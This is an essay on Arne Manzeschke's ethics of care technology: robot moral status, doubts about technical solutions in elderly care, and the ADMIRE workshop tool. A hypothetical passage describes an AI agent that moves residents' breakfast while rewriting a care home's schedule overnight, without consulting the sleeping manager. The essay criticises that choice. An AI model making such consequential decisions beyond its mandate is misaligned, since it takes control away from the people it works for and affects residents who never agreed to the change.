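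In the ADMIRE paper, Manzeschke and his colleagues differ from Coeckelbergh because they want to describe the relation before they judge it. Manzeschke's 2019 talk disagrees with him more substantially. In it, Manzeschke wanted people to find out what robots are first and derive their practice from that, whereas people usually adopt a practice and work out afterwards what it was. An ethics that considers only how a robot appears can also overlook the company that chose that appearance, for example by giving the robot large eyes. Still, Manzeschke kept asking in the same talk *as what* robots encounter people, which is very close to Coeckelbergh's question.

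Machine ethicists want to build robots that can handle moral considerations. The theologian Thorsten Moos summarises their reasoning as follows: once a machine has become an actor, consistency requires that it become a moral actor too. This reminds him of the holographic doctor in *Star Trek*, who has ethical subroutines. The practical argument is stronger than this comparison suggests. If a patient refuses her heart pills, the robot that brings them has to respond, whether by leaving, asking again or calling a doctor. Each response affects her health and her freedom, so the robot's makers should consider both.

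Moos also reports the reply of Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, who call this a category mistake. People can weigh reasons, whereas machines, however complex, can only calculate and so at most simulate morality. The argument depends on the claim that complexity makes no difference, and an opponent will ask why the same isn't true of brains. Current language models can set out reasons for and against giving the pills quite well. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would have to say that the model is not moved by these reasons, and then explain what would count as evidence that it was. Manzeschke's approach supports a more modest reply, which a machine ethicist could accept while still building the robot. Whoever programmed the robot to call the doctor did the moral work, or failed to, and should not be able to avoid responsibility by calling it a "moral machine".

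The Protestant theologians Axel Siegemund and Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt also deny that robots are subjects. Theology can give its own reason for this. If a person is someone whom God addresses and who has to answer, then responsibility is not an ability that engineers could add to a device. An advantage of this argument is that human dignity does not depend on performance, so a person with severe dementia remains a person even when a robot outperforms them at everything. But the argument will not persuade an unbeliever, and a believer might wonder how anyone can know whom God addresses. Manzeschke reaches a similar result through Plessner, without mentioning God, and he is more cautious. In his 2019 slides, he warns against two errors: treating robots as familiar beings because they resemble us, and shutting them out as alien because they differ.

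A being can also matter morally without bearing any responsibility, as babies do. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which calls the moral status of its models highly uncertain, announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them (Business Standard, October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, denies that AIs are conscious or suffer. According to TechSpot (December 2026), he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because it would make them hard to control. Manzeschke said in 2019 that the moral status of robots needed clarifying. The comparison with dogs that he and Gransche published in 2025 would imply that an AI system has nothing in it to protect.

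### AI agents and the four relations

The AI agents of late 2026 can work unaided for long stretches and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose the manager of Mrs Albrecht's home asks an agent one evening to rewrite the scheduling program to comply with a new rule on rest periods. By morning the agent has made a plan, written and tested the code, and passed parts of the job to other agents. It has also moved breakfast, because the rest periods clashed with the mealtimes.

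Interaction is the closest match, because the manager delegated both the work and the choice of method. But interaction includes negotiating priorities, and she was asleep when the priorities came into conflict. Coaction describes the nurses, who have to work within the new schedule the next day, better than it describes her. When one agent passes work to another, there is no person on either side, so none of the four relations applies. The scheme also doesn't account for time, such as how long ago a person last set the aims. It works better when applied to single decisions instead of whole jobs. The decision to move breakfast then stands out as the one for which the agent should have waited for the manager.

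The responsibility gap also looks different here, because an agent can leave a complete record of its steps, whereas nobody knew what the learning robot of 2019 had learned. The manager could read this record, although reading all of it might take so long that delegating would not be worthwhile. Her ignorance is therefore partly chosen, and people are more responsible when they choose not to know.

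Manzeschke's picture of sensor data setting off sequences of movements does not fit such an agent well. As far as anyone can tell from outside, the agent meets at least two of Derbolav's conditions for action, planning and pursuing a goal. Manzeschke and Gransche add that real cooperation requires a partner who can refuse to help, since otherwise the relationship is one of coercion or mere use. Language models now decline some requests. Manzeschke and Gransche could reply that training produced the refusal and that no preference lies behind it. But upbringing produces many human refusals, so they would have to say what a preference is, beyond a stable tendency to choose one thing and avoid another. They would presumably answer that only a living body that can suffer has anything at stake. If that is right, better planning will never make an agent answerable for the breakfasts, and the manager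 will still have to explain them to the residents.

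## Why does he doubt technical answers to social problems, and what does he propose?

People usually propose care robots and scheduling software because there are too few nurses. Manzeschke accepts that the shortage is real and that technology can ease it. In his 2014 article on assistive technology, he called such systems a technical "(partial) answer" to the ageing of the population. But he warned that the proposed care-insurance rules, which counted anyone who manages with a device as independent, could become a strong incentive to prefer technical solutions to personal ones. The rules would favour sensors over visits without anyone having decided that sensors are better or looked at the old person.

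### One means for many problems

Manzeschke made the point more generally in slides on care that he showed at a conference in Nuremberg in June 2016. Evangelische Akademie Tutzing (2016), a Protestant academy, had invited both doubters and enthusiasts for progress to the conference. He listed the reasons people give for using technology in care and its stated aims of autonomy, participation and safety. He also described technology as a means people apply to many different social problems.

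One example is the smart home for old people, whose promoters' expectations he described in the 2014 article. They expected that old people would stay in their own flats and that remote services would notice when their health failed. Children who had moved away would keep in touch, nurses and neighbours would coordinate their help, and the arrangement would save money. These are different problems. A district without a doctor needs one, and a daughter who lives far away may mostly need a more flexible employer. A package of sensors seems to solve them all only if someone has first described each as a lack of information.

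The early products had little success. Manzeschke suspected that this was why the research ministry set up a new programme in 2011 that gave more weight to the social side, but he noted that the basic idea stayed the same. He also pointed out that research on a technical system already involves a moral decision, because the money can't then be spent on other options. When the moderator of the Ethics Council's 2019 conference asked the ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn for one wish, she replied, "I need money!", according to the transcript from Deutscher Ethikrat. She complained of a glaring imbalance between funding for developing technology and funding for thinking about it.

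Cordula Endter, who spoke just before Manzeschke at that conference, described how developers adjust their image of old people to suit the product. They picture old people as needy when justifying the device, and as competent and open to technology when showing that somebody will use it. Maibaum, Bischof and Hergesell (2023), in *Wie kommt die KI in die Pflege*, also argue that care and technology have to be made available to each other, and trace how innovation policy, the logic of development and the field of care itself each do this. Schicktanz and Schweda (2021), in *Aging 4.0?*, cite a review of more than 500 articles on such technologies, which found that developers had built most of the technologies without explicit ethical consideration.

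Critics often call this habit "solutionism", a word that the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised in 2013. Manzeschke does not use it in the 2014 article, the 2019 talk or the ADMIRE paper. It does appear in the German debate on care, for instance in the title of an essay by Schaller and Fischer (2024), *Partizipative Technikentwicklung mit pflegenden Angehörigen zwischen Solutionismus und Humanismus*. The word is a fairly good description of what he criticises, but readers could take it to mean that he wants less technology in care, and he has said the opposite.

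### Provision and care

On 25 February 2019 Manzeschke gave a lecture in Vienna whose title translates as "Technical provision or human care: that would be the false alternative". He held a seminar for managers under the same title the next day, according to the list from Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg. "Provision" translates *Versorgung*, supplying people with what they need, and "care" translates *Sorge*, which also means worry. In March 2020 he gave another lecture in Vienna, entitled "Technical provision or human care?"

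His 2014 article helps explain why the alternative would be false. In it he described care as concern for people who can no longer fully look after themselves, and wrote that it may include technical elements as long as the person's own aims and wishes stay central. By that definition, care can include using a hoist, but a nurse who washes someone in silence while thinking about the next room is only providing a service.

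He was blunter in an interview with the Viennese bioethics institute IMABE, summarised in katholisch.at's *Pflege der Zukunft braucht "intelligenten Mix aus Mensch und Technik"*. He saw "a lot of reticence and ignorance" about technology in the care sector. Given the shortage of staff and the growing need for care, he said, it was an "illusion" to think that care doesn't need technology because it is about people. Intelligent beds and transport systems already take over simple logistics, and technology should leave carers time to attend to people.

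This hope is the weak point of his position. A care home that saves an hour a day with a transport robot can use the hour for its residents, but it can also cut a job. The gerontologist Heidrun Mollenkopf said at the 2019 conference that if the aim is only to save on carers, old people lose out in every generation. Manzeschke (2017) himself expected autonomous systems to displace human work, and asked which abilities and social ties would disappear with it. The freed hour would need to be protected, perhaps by a rule that a home may not reduce its staff when it buys the robot.

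In the IMABE interview he gave another reason to keep people involved in care, which would hold even if robots became very good at it. By looking after others, people learn what it means to be there for someone and to take responsibility. He warned that if carers neglected this, society could in the long run lose empathy and the ability to hold out when things get hard. The ADMIRE paper cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who has written about "moral deskilling" of this kind. But a daughter who has nursed her father for six years has probably learned the lesson, and people could easily use the argument as an excuse for leaving her without help. It is also an empirical question whether people would lose empathy or practise it elsewhere.

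### Solution and redemption

In 2020 Manzeschke contributed a chapter on robot ethics to *Roboter als (Er-)Lösung?*, a volume whose subtitle calls for future care to follow the Christian image of the human. The title plays on *Lösung* ("solution") and *Erlösung* ("redemption"), which suggests a theological objection to technical solutions. Christians hope that God will redeem them from suffering and death, so a society that expects this from its machines wrongly treats something to be hoped for as something it can build. On this view, frailty would be part of human life, and it would be a mistake to treat it purely as a defect, even if machines could repair it.

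Manzeschke doesn't make this argument in the 2014 article. He explains care there by quoting the psychologist Carol Gilligan, "Not to turn away from someone in need", although the same thought can be found in the parable of the Good Samaritan. He also writes that excluding people from the rights and goods of social life would deny them their *Bestimmung*, their destiny or calling as human beings. The word has a long Protestant history, and the theologian Johann Joachim Spalding published a famous book on the *Bestimmung* of the human being in 1748, but Manzeschke uses it to explain German welfare law. He asked in the title of a 2017 lecture whether medicine is a service or a gift, but his objection to the insurance rules is simply that they reward savings at the expense of human contact.

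Manzeschke may well care about this because of his faith, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Mollenkopf told the same conference, without any theology, that talk of technical possibilities creates the illusion that people could solve every problem with technology, although everyone will still become dependent, fall ill and die.

### Is ADMIRE for or against technical solutions?

The practical proposal is ADMIRE, the workshop tool for uncovering hidden images of humans and machines. Its purpose is not entirely clear. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Manzeschke and colleagues write that these images "often prevent the implementation of 'technological solutions' to social problems". The inner quotation marks suggest that they distrust such solutions, but "prevent" suggests that they would like them to work.

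The rest of the paper mostly supports the second reading. The authors want to avoid the mismatches between developers' and users' assumptions that can make a product fail. The earlier conference paper by Manzeschke and colleagues, from May 2025, had a co-author at Volkswagen and began with what it takes to build "responsible, consumer-oriented technical systems". There is nothing wrong with wanting to build products people will use, since even a good hearing aid doesn't help if nobody wears it. Yet the authors also call it short-sighted to approach the challenges of new technology from a purely technical perspective, and they began their tests by asking what problem the machine should address.

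However, a mismatch sometimes protects people. Suppose an old man refuses to wear an alarm pendant because it makes him feel like a patient. A team that learns this could disguise the pendant as a watch, or ask whether he would rather give a neighbour a key. Either would remove the mismatch, but only the second casts doubt on the technical solution, and a team can use ADMIRE to arrive at either.

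### ADMIRE step by step

In a guided workshop, developers work through a ring of boxes, each with its own questions. Suppose a company is designing a cup for people with dementia, who may forget to drink. A sensor in the cup measures how much one user, Mr Lorenz, drinks. If he has drunk nothing for an hour, a loudspeaker in the kitchen plays a reminder. If he has drunk less than 1.2 litres by six o'clock, his daughter gets a message. Similar reminders are common; Schicktanz and Schweda mention prompts for meals, exercise and medication.

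The team starts with the human–machine relation, which it can classify by the four types described earlier, from use to coaction. The developers classify the relation as use, because a cup is a tool. But Mr Lorenz doesn't decide when the loudspeaker comes on. His daughter has given some control to the device.

The team then turns to the use-case scenario, a short account of where the device will operate and what it should achieve. Most teams already have one because funding applications usually require it. The workshop leader asks how the system should react to what the user does, how the developers expect the user to react, and which reactions would be undesirable. In the team's scenario, Mr Lorenz hears the voice and drinks. After some thought, somebody suggests that he might search the flat for the person speaking.

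The team then turns the scenario into a use-case diagram, a standard software engineering drawing that links people and systems to the functions they can use. Lines connect the daughter to "set target" and "receive message", and Mr Lorenz to "measure" and "remind". No line connects him to a function for turning off the voice, because the developers hadn't thought of one.

The team uses the diagram to identify roles, which carry expectations about how someone will act, think and feel. Mr Lorenz is supposed to comply and his daughter to supervise, even while she is at work. The device takes measurements and also gives repeated reminders, as a relative might.

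Roles lead to potentials and needs as well as deficits. The team has listed only one deficit, forgetting. A nurse in the workshop adds that a man like Mr Lorenz may still make coffee for his neighbour every afternoon, and will drink two cups himself if she stays. He needs company as well as fluid. On the technical side, needs correspond to functional requirements. The cup's requirement is awkward, because he has to drink only from that cup for it to work.

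The team can now look for norms, the rules that go with a role, and the values behind them. The norm is to drink 1.2 litres a day, and the values are health and safety. That amount would be wrong for a man whose doctor has told him to drink less because of a weak heart. The values also don't include hospitality, although he practises it every day.

Finally, the developers ask what image of the human all this implies, and whether they want to see people that way. They might conclude that they have pictured Mr Lorenz as a tank that somebody has to keep full. They could then add an off switch, have the system invite the neighbour over at three, or abandon the cup. Schicktanz and Schweda would probably prefer the invitation, because they value technology that lets old people do something for others.

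### Why the results are only plausible

To get from one box to the next, the team makes what Manzeschke and colleagues call abductions. An abduction starts from something people observe and arrives at a hypothesis that would explain it:

If A were true, C would be no surprise. C is the case. So A may be true.

If the street is wet, it has probably rained, but a street-cleaning lorry may have gone past, so it would be a fallacy to conclude that it has definitely rained. Manzeschke and colleagues admit that their own inferences are not strictly valid either. They see no way to do better, because the images that guided a design were mostly unconscious and so are not available as premises for a deduction.

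In the example, the off switch may be missing because the developers think Mr Lorenz can't judge for himself, because an insurer pays only for complete records, or because the team ran out of time. If the insurer is the cause, the image of the human is in the insurer's contract, and a workshop with engineers won't change it.

The authors don't set the order of the boxes or how many a team must use, but they warn that the more boxes a team leaves out, the more likely it is to draw false conclusions. That is reasonable if each box brings in new information, as the nurse did. But if the team merely derives each box from the one before, an early mistake will carry over into every later box.

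Looking for unconscious assumptions carries a further danger. The developers can explain why they left out the switch, but a workshop leader who is convinced that they hold a hidden image of the human can always reply that they are unaware of it. A sensible precaution would be to write down a rival explanation for every finding and check which one fits the rest of the design better.

### The evidence so far

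Manzeschke and colleagues have tested ADMIRE in four settings, two of which they class as before the fact and two as after it. In one of the first two, the developers still had to build the product from scratch. In the other, the product was already close to its market launch, when a company is unlikely to change much. In the remaining two, people wanted reassurance about design decisions they had already made, which may have inclined them to find it.

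Software engineers, interdisciplinary research groups, and practitioners from nursing and social work have also taken part in workshops with the tool. So far these have been offered only in German, and an English one would have to be negotiated. All the groups reportedly worked well with the tool but needed different guidance. The use-case diagram was chosen partly because people can supposedly understand it without technical knowledge, but while the engineers grasped it at once, the practitioners did not. This is a problem for the tool, because the diagram is supposed to connect the two groups.

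Manzeschke and colleagues, judging their own tool, conclude that the analysis led to a "more differentiated and accurate understanding" of the human–machine relation. They say experts also evaluated it, but they don't name the experts or give their findings. They report no comparison group or outcome measure, and no example of a design that a team changed because of a workshop. The journal classes the article as a "Perspective", so readers shouldn't expect a full trial. But "accurate" is a strong claim, because they also say that no one has direct access to the images the analysis deals with.

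A fair test wouldn't be very hard to set up. Several teams could work on the same device, half using ADMIRE and half spending the same time talking to a nurse and a few old people. Researchers could then compare what each team changed and whether people were still using the devices a year later. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether any benefit came from ADMIRE's boxes or just from the chance to stop and talk.

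### Describing without judging

The company can still sell the cup even if the workshop makes it realise that it has pictured Mr Lorenz as a tank. Manzeschke and colleagues intend ADMIRE to describe how people and machines relate, not to prescribe how they should. They separate description from prescription because ethical judgements rest on images of the human, which people can examine only once they are explicit. Someone who sees Mr Lorenz mainly as a patient at risk will find the cup kind, while someone who sees him as a host will find it insulting. If they start by arguing over whether the cup is acceptable, they may never discover why they disagree. Engineers may also talk more freely when nobody is judging them, though Manzeschke and colleagues don't give this as a reason.

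The separation isn't complete. In the 2025 version, the last step was to ask how people appear in the relation. The 2026 version adds the question of whether this perception "is what we are aiming for", which goes beyond description. The addition improves the tool, but in a workshop for developers "we" means the developers. Mr Lorenz isn't there, and they may be content with a view of him that he would hate.

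In their study of assistive technology, Manzeschke and his co-authors drew up guidelines under which nobody should use such a system with a cognitively impaired person without a separate assessment that takes account of what that person would presumably want. A group using MEESTAR, his earlier model for ethical assessment, can advise against a system altogether. A company could ignore this advice unless a funder or regulator made it binding.

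At the 2019 conference, Mollenkopf mentioned an existing catalogue of questions for deciding on technology in a particular case. The questions cover what problem the technology should solve, what alternatives people have considered, who decides, and whether anyone will check later that the decision made sense. The sample questions in the ADMIRE paper leave out alternatives, although Manzeschke's own criticism of technical solutions implies that people should consider them. The developers of the cup could have asked, before they drew a diagram, whether it would be enough for somebody to come for coffee at three.
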